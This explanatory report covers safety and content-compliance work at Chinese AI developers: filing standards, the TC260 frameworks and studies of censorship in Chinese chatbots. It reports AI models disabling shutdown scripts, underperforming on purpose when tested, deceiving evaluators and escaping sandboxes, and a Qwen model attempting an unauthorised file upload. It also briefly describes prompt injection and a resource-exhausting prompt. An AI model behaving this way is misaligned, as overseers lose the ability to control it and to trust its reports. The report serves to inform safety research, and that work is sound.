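# Safety research and safety staffing at Chinese frontier AI developers

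## What does "safety" mean at a Chinese AI developer?

Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest AI models, and developers in many other countries use them. The main builders are four internet groups (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and the younger firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Their word for safety, *anquan* (安全), is broader than its usual English translation. Anquan work can include stopping a chatbot from discussing banned political subjects, patching software vulnerabilities, and checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Any estimate of how much safety work a Chinese developer does therefore depends heavily on which of these tasks it includes.

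### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety (roughly, protection against accidents) or security (roughly, protection against attackers), depending on the context. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warned that this ambiguity conflates three subjects: the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests outside China, the cybersecurity of AI models, and the control of politically sensitive content.

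English versions of the same official document can differ on whether to use "security" or "safety" in the title. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a guide for companies that offer chatbots and similar services. The committee's English title was *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the same text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). CSET said it chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with sabotage or deliberate abuse. That is a fair reason, although some of the contents, such as the guidelines for answering questions about China's political system, fit neither English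 word well.

The English name of TC260's general framework for AI risks also varies. The committee calls it the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, while a news account, BABL AI's *China Unveils Comprehensive AI Security Governance Framework at Cybersecurity Forum*, uses "security" instead. A reader who saw both names could easily take them for two policies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title contains the single word anquan, which the English version translates as "AI safety and security".

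Analysts have since disagreed about that pledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took it as evidence that developers in China and the United States agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, pointed out that ten of the signatories had also contributed to a set of content standards then being drafted, under which "red-teaming" largely means checking a model's answers against a list of forbidden themes. If the signatories understood the pledge that way, they promised much less than an English reader would assume.

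Context can sometimes settle the meaning. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI anquan. The phrase appeared in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the document discussed AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. Which threats it had in mind remained unclear.

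### Three kinds of work

**Content safety** means keeping a model from producing text or images that are illegal, politically forbidden or harmful to users. Typically, testers give the model questions written to provoke bad answers and mark the failures. Engineers then train the model on better answers, and the testers repeat the questions after every update. These tests often cover both political and ordinary harms. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions, gives the example of FlagEval, a testing platform run by the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. FlagEval's "Safety and values" section includes tests for slander of the Communist Party and for disclosure of private information.

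**Cybersecurity of the AI system** means protecting the model and the software around it from attackers and from faults they could exploit. According to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree made DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reason endlessly. Anyone who knew the prompt could have used it to waste the operator's computing power. A company's engineers have to find inputs like this before outsiders do. They also have to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent that reads the page obeys them. China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could use prompt injection to make the agent software OpenClaw leak data, according to AI Safety in China.

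**Frontier safety** concerns severe risks from the most capable models: help with weapons or cyberattacks, deception of the people in charge, and loss of human control. Alibaba described an example of this work when it launched its model Qwen4-Max in November 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks but kept data for defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. The company also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

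Content safety and frontier safety both cover questions such as how to make a nerve agent. Content testers check only whether the model refuses to answer. A model that refuses every time can still have the dangerous knowledge, so frontier testers also want to know what it could explain if someone got past the refusal. They find out through a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do regardless of what it is willing to do.

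The word "cyber" also causes confusion, because a model can be the target of an attack or the tool for one. Protecting a model from attack is cybersecurity, and limiting its use as a tool for attacks is frontier safety. Some incidents belong to both. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed-off environment, as Stan reported. A security engineer would treat this as a possible data leak, while a frontier-safety researcher would ask why the model attempted it.

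Chinese standards put these kinds of work into one text. In the national standard that grew out of TC260's guide, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a single list of model-training measures for companies includes testing the model's answers, auditing their code for vulnerabilities and inspecting the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. The 2024 guide went further by telling providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But the guide had no specific tests for these dangers, and the first draft of the national standard left the passage out, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes. Passing an assessment under the guide showed a good deal about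 a model's answers but very little about frontier risks.

### Where the work enters a model

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and so picks up language, facts and many skills. Safety staff can filter the text used at this stage. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers and acts by showing it examples of good replies, rewarding the outputs they prefer and letting it practise on tasks with checkable results.

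Developers do most of their alignment work during post-training. Alignment means training a model to act on its developers' and users' intentions within set limits. Post-training also gives models new abilities. Zhipu kept the same underlying model for GLM-5.3 and credited most of the improvement to post-training, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). By the company's figures, coding ability rose 50 percent over GLM-5.2, and performance on cybersecurity tasks also improved. So a post-training team is not necessarily a safety team, even when alignment is part of its job.

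Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red team may be looking for a politically unacceptable answer, a leaked password or usable advice on making a pathogen, so readers can learn little from the term alone about which kind of safety a company is working on. A guardrail model is a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the main model, that labels or blocks what users type and what the main model replies. A chatbot can therefore behave well because of its own training or because a guardrail model filters its conversations.

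The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company controls the filters on its own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and can retrain it to refuse less.

### The companies and their models

Chinese developers have published weights far more freely than the leading American companies, but in late 2026 their practices vary. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Сизов (2026) in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*. Yet Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised to release smaller versions later. Baidu long kept its models closed but has begun to publish the weights of some flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). ByteDance offers its Seed 2.1 models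 through its own apps and a paid API (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*), and DoNews' *字节Seed* carries a report that the company is committed to proprietary models.

| Company | Flagship or newest main model (2026) | Parent business or start-up | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November) | E-commerce and cloud computing | Closed, unlike earlier flagships |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.1 (June) | Short video and social media (TikTok, Douyin) | Closed |
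| Tencent | Hunyuan 4 (November) | Messaging and games (WeChat) | Some earlier models open |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview (November) | Internet search | Some earlier flagships open |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | Start-up | Open |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Start-up | Earlier Kimi models open |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 (autumn) | Start-up | Open-weight series, staged release |

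DeepSeek's entry is V4.1-Flash. "Flash" usually marks a company's lighter model, but DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4.1-Flash beats its older and nominally larger V4-Pro, and the company began sending V4-Pro customers to the new model in September. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, noted that anyone can download the weights and use them commercially. In a staged release such as Zhipu's, a company first offers a model through a service it controls, then publishes the weights after further checks.

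MiniMax and StepFun are start-ups that also train their own large models. So do Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and chips.

### The state bodies

Four official bodies come up constantly in accounts of Chinese AI safety.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI, and a company needs its review before it can offer a generative AI service to the public.
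- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the ministry for the technology industry.
- TC260, the standards committee, turns broad rules into technical requirements that a company can test against.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that tests models and organises industry commitments.

In practice, the regulator relies on the standards committee. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, said in 2024 that companies must assess their own services when they register them, and that these assessments largely followed TC260's guide (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a recorded talk). Companies also helped draft the 2025 national standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Huawei Cloud and Ant.

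The name of a safety benchmark does not always show which risks it covers. CAICT's first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, included items on whether a model sought power or showed hostility to humanity. Ding observed in ChinAI that the update for the first quarter of 2025, under the same name, reported results only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

### What outsiders can see

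Outsiders cannot observe these companies' safety work directly, so they have to judge it from indirect evidence. Research papers are the easiest evidence to collect. Concordia AI keeps a dataset of Chinese papers on frontier safety and distinguishes frontier risks from toxicity, bias and content security. But papers overrepresent groups that have reasons to publish, and a company may do a great deal of testing without publishing any of it. Sheehan noted in 2024 that university groups produced much of China's technical safety research and that the leading companies published relatively little.

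Developers also release reports with their models, in which they choose what to disclose. Job advertisements name teams and describe duties that no paper mentions, but they are evidence only of an intention to hire, not that anyone took the post. Companies' filings with the regulator include a safety assessment, though the public generally learns only that the service is registered. Tests by outside groups are the best check on how a model behaves. They are weaker evidence of effort, since a model may behave well because a large safety team worked on it or because a few people copied a published method.

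Outsiders cannot see private testing, internal budgets, or the time that engineers with other job titles spend on safety. Even a specific public statement can be hard to check. In its account of Qwen4-Max, Alibaba names the kind of data it removed, but outsiders without access to the training set cannot tell how much there was or how thoroughly the company removed it.

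## What do state content rules require before and after launch?

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must satisfy regulators about the chatbot's training data and answers. This duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures are short and general. The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect that November, succeeding TC260-003, a guide that TC260 published in February 2024.

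The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so falling short of it is not in itself an offence. But the drafters wrote it to support filing, the registration required of services offered to the public, and a company that ignored it would have trouble launching. CSET's translators doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often replace their models.

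Suppose a company is preparing an ordinary text chatbot for the general public.

### Checking the training data

Staff have to check each data source before the company collects anything from it, whether the source is a website's domain, a commercial supplier or an open dataset. They estimate from a random sample how much of the source contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. If the share is above 5 percent, the company may not use the source. Staff repeat the check after collection, because the collected data may differ from the sample.

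The company must then filter all the data, including data from sources that passed. To test the filtering, human reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images and so on), and at least 96 percent must be clean. Automated tools must also check at least 10 percent of the total, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments), that means scanning 2 trillion tokens, so the company needs fast classifiers.

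Staff also check where the data came from, looking for licences, purchase contracts and the consent of people whose personal information appears in it. Foreign and domestic data must be in "reasonable" proportion, but the standard sets no ratio.

The rules also cover annotators, the people who write or mark the example answers used in post-training. Annotators must take safety training and pass an assessment, and they may not review their own work. Each batch of examples meant to teach a skill needs only a manual spot check, but a reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer.

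### The risk list and the question banks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. They determine what the company filters and tests for.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum content questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
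| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invasion of privacy | None | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers, for example in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

The company builds a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and updates it at least once a week. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list itself. It also writes at least 2,000 content questions that might draw a bad answer. The minimums for individual risks account for 1,130 of these questions.

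Two smaller banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions that the model should decline, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks. The other has at least 500 questions that the model should answer. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without this second bank, a company could pass the refusal test with a model that declined every question about China. The company must update all its question banks at least once a month.

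### A worked example

For the test, the company draws at least 1,000 content questions for human marking, at least 1,000 for automated marking, and at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. The results below are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from the standard.

| Test | Result | Rate | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, marked by people | 931 of 1,000 answers clean | 93.1% | At least 90% | Pass |
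| Content, marked by software | 918 of 1,000 answers clean | 91.8% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 289 of 300 refused | 96.3% | At least 95% | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 21 of 300 refused | 7.0% | At most 5% | Fail |

The model has to pass every test, and it fails because it refuses too many questions it should answer. Engineers retrain it to refuse less. The next version refuses only 13 of the questions it should answer, or 4.3 percent, which is a pass. But it refuses 284 of the questions it should decline, one short of the required 285. A third version refuses 286 of the questions it should decline and 14 of those it should answer, and passes.

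The pass marks are less strict than they may look. A model can give a bad answer to one content question in ten and still pass, and there is no separate pass mark for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 on privacy, a sample of 1,000 will include about 10 of them, and a model that got them all wrong would lose only one percentage point. A model that wrongly refuses 6 percent of acceptable questions on average would also pass a 300-question test by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

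The test is demanding in one respect, because the 90 percent mark applies to the model's own output before any other processing. The company cannot reach it by placing a guardrail model in front of a badly behaved one, and has to change the model itself, usually in post-training.

### Assessment and filing

The test results go into a wider safety assessment. Much of this assessment consists of checking the logs of rejected data sources, the annotators' training records and the reports of code audits. Assessors also interview some staff, including the person in charge of intellectual property and the people who monitor the service.

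The company then sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, together with documents such as the annotation rules, keyword list and test questions. Officials review the submission and test the model themselves before the central CAC decides. Services that pass appear on a public list. If a company builds an app on a model someone else has already filed, it can usually register with the provincial office instead, which is a shorter process.

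The filing duty covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public.

### Running the service

After launch, the company must screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. It must announce that people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material will lose access, and enforce that rule. It must also watch for attacks such as prompt injection, handle complaints within a stated time, and let users stop the company from training on their conversations. If that option is in a menu, it should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

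The number of monitoring staff must suit the size of the service, although the standard gives no ratio of staff to users. Their duties include following changes in national policy and analysing complaints from outside. The company must reassess the model's safety after every important update.

| Step | Work for staff |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sample each source twice; check licences, contracts and consent; read samples of filtered data |
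| Annotation | Write the rules; train and assess annotators; review every safety example |
| Test preparation | Add keywords every week; revise questions every month; maintain classifiers for all 31 risks |
| Safety assessment | Mark at least 1,600 answers by hand; gather records; prepare colleagues for interviews |
| Filing | Compile the documents; answer officials' questions; fix the faults they find |
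| Live service | Watch inputs; suspend abusive users; handle complaints; follow policy changes |
| Model update | Repeat the safety assessment and keep the results |

This work is ongoing, and a company with several products has to repeat much of it for each one. It mostly requires careful readers, policy specialists and engineers who can build classifiers, and involves very little research into how models reason or why they might deceive.

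### Labels, companions and minors

Regulators have since added duties for particular products. The labelling standard, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), took effect in September 2025 and, unlike the chatbot standard, is compulsory. It covers both explicit and implicit labels on AI-generated material. People can see or hear explicit labels, such as a line of text on an image, while implicit labels are stored in the file's data, where software can read them.

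The CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it applies to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" but not to tutoring bots or office assistants. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final text softens this to a duty to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

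The final rules for children are tougher than the draft. Providers must offer separate modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. The national standard places lighter duties on general chatbots. If these chatbots are suitable for minors, they must let guardians limit how minors use them. Otherwise, they must keep minors out.

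Regulators have punished some breaches. Mills (2026) reported in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC sanctioned apps for labelling violations that year, including ByteDance's video editor, Jianying, and its image and video generator, Jimeng AI. The CAC's Shanghai office had run special enforcement actions against generative AI services in late 2025, according to *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird.

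### Where the rules stop

The Interim Measures apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without filing anything under them.

The 31 risks concern what a model might output. They do not include deceiving testers, evading shutdown or breaking into other computers. A company could include questions about nerve agents in its question banks, under terrorism or danger to health, but the standard does not call for a dangerous-capability evaluation. The final text also lacks the 2024 guide's warning about AI that might deceive people or copy itself.

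None of these rules is triggered by a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, so a small customer-service bot and the country's most capable model go through the same content tests if both are open to the public. By contrast, California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

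A separate regulation on ethics reviews, which MIIT and nine other bodies issued on April 2, 2026, comes closer to a check during development. AI Safety in China reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and that certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. These reviews could cover a dangerous model long before launch. Their effect will depend on supporting standards that CAICT and another state institute have yet to write.

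### What the 2026 framework adds

Official thinking about frontier risks has moved well ahead of the binding rules. TC260 sets it out in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and updated every September since. The 2025 version introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read that version as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

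TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third version, came out on September 14, 2026, and is much more specific about how control might fail. It lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" among the risks of models themselves. A model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, or hide its real abilities. The framework cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Other models deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested, or broke out of a closed environment into real outside systems to raise their scores.

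TC260 also notes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether people will still be able to predict and control where it goes. Under one of the framework's five principles, on preventing loss of control, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. President Xi Jinping had used almost the same words at an AI conference earlier in 2026, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, so the wording has backing from the top of the government. The framework still uses anquan in the broad sense, however, and also counts foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply as a safety risk.

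The framework is not binding, so a company that skipped every test for deception would break no rule by doing so. Mills's article wrongly describes it as mandating controls. In an interview for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that the framework was not compulsory and called it a measuring stick that regulators could use when they supervise companies. That gives it some force, since a company that wants its next filing approved has reason to follow its regulator's preferences.

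The framework contains something like a capability criterion. It grades risk by where people use a system, how many use it, and how intelligent it is. For now the grades only guide the choice of precautions, but regulators could attach duties to the higher grades.

Some officials acknowledge that testing is incomplete even for more familiar risks. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails (央视新闻, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

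### Official moves since September

On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its innovation department, said the government would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under supervision.

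Standards for the whole life of a system could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out. 凤凰网 also notes that China's current five-year plan calls for exploring "trigger-based" regulation. If the trigger were a model's capabilities, China would have a kind of rule it now lacks. The phrase could equally mean that regulators step in after an incident or once a product has enough users.

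AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that the promise has no date. The process may be slow. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a single national AI law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe", according to AI Safety in China. Legal scholars have nevertheless published several model AI laws, and some of their recent proposals explicitly address extreme risks. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but AI Safety in China found that it contained no new legal requirements.

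Technical standards may arrive sooner. TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026, and the group's chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called at its first meeting for anticipating frontier risks, AI Safety in China reported. TC260's priorities for the year included AI agents and guardrails. It has since proposed eight standards on agents, six of them for the next one to two years. The proposals deal mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but they also mention limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

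## How is political compliance built into the models?

The chatbot standard covers both what users type and what the model answers, so companies control political content in the model and in the software around it. If a Chinese chatbot doesn't properly answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, its training data may have lacked the facts, or post-training may have taught it to refuse. A hidden instruction may also have steered its answer, or a filter may have blocked the question or removed the reply.

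### From training data to the screen

Control begins with the choice of training data. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the CAC reported after a 2025 campaign against AI abuse that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set standards for its web crawling. But training data can have a political slant even if the company removes nothing, because censors have been deleting text from the Chinese web for decades. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of this bias in every model tested.

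Chinese state media in the training data can also slant a model's answers. Fortune (2026) described an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose training data had contained almost no Chinese state media. Researchers trained the model further on 6,400 state-scripted news examples, after which its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original model had called it an autocracy. This was extra training on a finished model, so the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens of training data would probably have a weaker effect.

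Post-training is more direct, because developers can teach the model approved answers to sensitive questions or train it to refuse them. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 questions that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censored and put them to V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13 percent. Because the questions were chosen from those R1 censored, V3 was bound to censor fewer, but such a wide gap suggests that much of R1's political behaviour came from its later training.

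DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that it skipped this step in 96 percent of refusals. When researchers made it skip the reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so skipping the reasoning does little to cause refusals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in the internal activity of both R1 and Qwen3.

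A company can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, which is a usually hidden set of instructions that the service adds to the start of each conversation. Outsiders know least about this layer. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that the China Media Project got Qwen3 to list rules for answering questions about China, which included staying positive and avoiding criticism. For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the listed rules were to be neutral and objective. A single fixed prompt would probably have produced the same list each time, so Qwen3 may have learned these rules in training.

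The filters around a model are easier to study, because they leave traces in the data that the service sends to the user's browser. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decoded this data for five chatbots in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. Filters stopped some questions before they reached the model. Other questions set off a web search, and the service ended the exchange once the results came back. On every service except Baidu's, if the filter on questions stopped a question once, it stopped it all five times.

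The services also delete answers that the user has already begun to read. A filter checks the reply as it appears, and if it finds something forbidden, the service replaces the text with an error message. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, and the service replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. This kind of blocking is inconsistent because it depends on the wording of each reply. The services deleted at least one answer to 349 questions, but deleted every answer to only 29 of them.

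| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Where most blocks occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 186 | Answer |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 117 | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Question |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Question |

The table leaves out refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low count does not show that it answers questions openly. The researchers repeated the test from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found no difference in how the services blocked questions.

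### Separating the model from the service

Researchers can test where refusals come from by putting the same questions to the company's own service and to a downloaded copy of the model running on their own hardware. If both refuse, the behaviour is probably in the weights. If only the company's service refuses, the refusal comes from something the company has added outside the model.

In 2024, Nancy Yu made an early comparison of this kind for the newsletter ChinaTalk, testing versions of the models on the foreign platform Hugging Face and on the companies' Chinese sites. When asked whether people should be punished for mocking national leaders, Alibaba's model on Hugging Face defended mockery as free speech, while the version on Alibaba's own platform said the answer depended on the type of government. DeepSeek's model took the government's side on both platforms, which suggests that its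 training was the cause. *R1dacted* later confirmed that R1 censors even when its weights are run locally, without DeepSeek's servers.

Error messages are another clue to whether the model or a separate filter blocked a response. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent prompts on 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API and sometimes got back only the message "Content Exists Risk". A model would normally refuse in a sentence of its own, so a bare error suggests a filter on the server. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max in a test on Taiwan's status. Outsiders have only clues like these when a model is closed, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between weights and filters opaque in such cases.

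Even tests of open models can give misleading results if the tester doesn't check who is hosting the model. Many researchers use OpenRouter, a service that forwards questions to a company hosting the model, and that company may have added its own system prompt or retrained the model.

Political control trained into a model's weights is present in every copy, but it isn't permanent. Independent groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, and it kept its reasoning ability. Evidence conflicts on whether censorship survives distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which R1's censorship passed to its distilled versions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* covers tests by the company CTGT, using 152 pairs of prompts, in which distilled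 models did not always retain the censorship.

### How much do the models hold back?

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. No foreign model refused more than 3 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

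Deliberate compliance is the most likely main cause of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, although comparing finished models cannot prove it. If Chinese training data were the main cause, Chinese models should answer much more freely in English, but Pan and Xu found that switching language made far less difference than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology does not explain it well either.

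In a more recent experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They changed only the place names, setting each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 percent of the requests about China and 24 percent of the same requests about a foreign democracy. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in Chinese cities. American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

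The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 percent of mobilisation requests even when the activity supported the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left a lot of criticism alone but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

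These refusal rates come from English prompts. In Chinese, 23 percent of political answers, compared with 2 percent in English, avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. A test that counts only refusals will therefore miss much of the control that Chinese users encounter.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, measures how far models agree with Chinese government narratives. For its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, it used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives as American models. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek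 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts them at 5 percent of responses in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1.

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the narratives in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Its score in Chinese was close to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September, so the September and December scores are not comparable. The 26 percent is the share of narratives the model agreed with, not the share of answers that were censored.

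CAISI is hardly neutral, since its DeepSeek announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that American AI dominates, but the academic studies reach similar conclusions. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give no results on political narratives, so its latest figures on that topic are a year old.

ChinAI reports that CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested the full-size R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. The figure is hard to interpret without the test questions, and "sensitive" may cover more than politics. Still, it explains why a developer cannot simply train a model to give clean final answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's reasoning that its final answers left out or rewrote, so anyone who could see the reasoning could read them.

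### Differences between companies

China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes visits to several developers in 2026 and tests of their models. Zhipu's and Moonshot's models answered sensitive questions more freely than Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, which kept closer to the Party's line. It hypothesizes that company culture explains the difference. The CAC seemed to be leaving companies to decide how to enforce its rules, and Alibaba is a large bureaucracy used to following them, while meetings at Zhipu and Moonshot were informal and held over pizza or fried fish.

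DeepSeek is a start-up too, but its models became stricter after China's leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted them. In June 2025, the China Media Project called R1-0528 the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to then.

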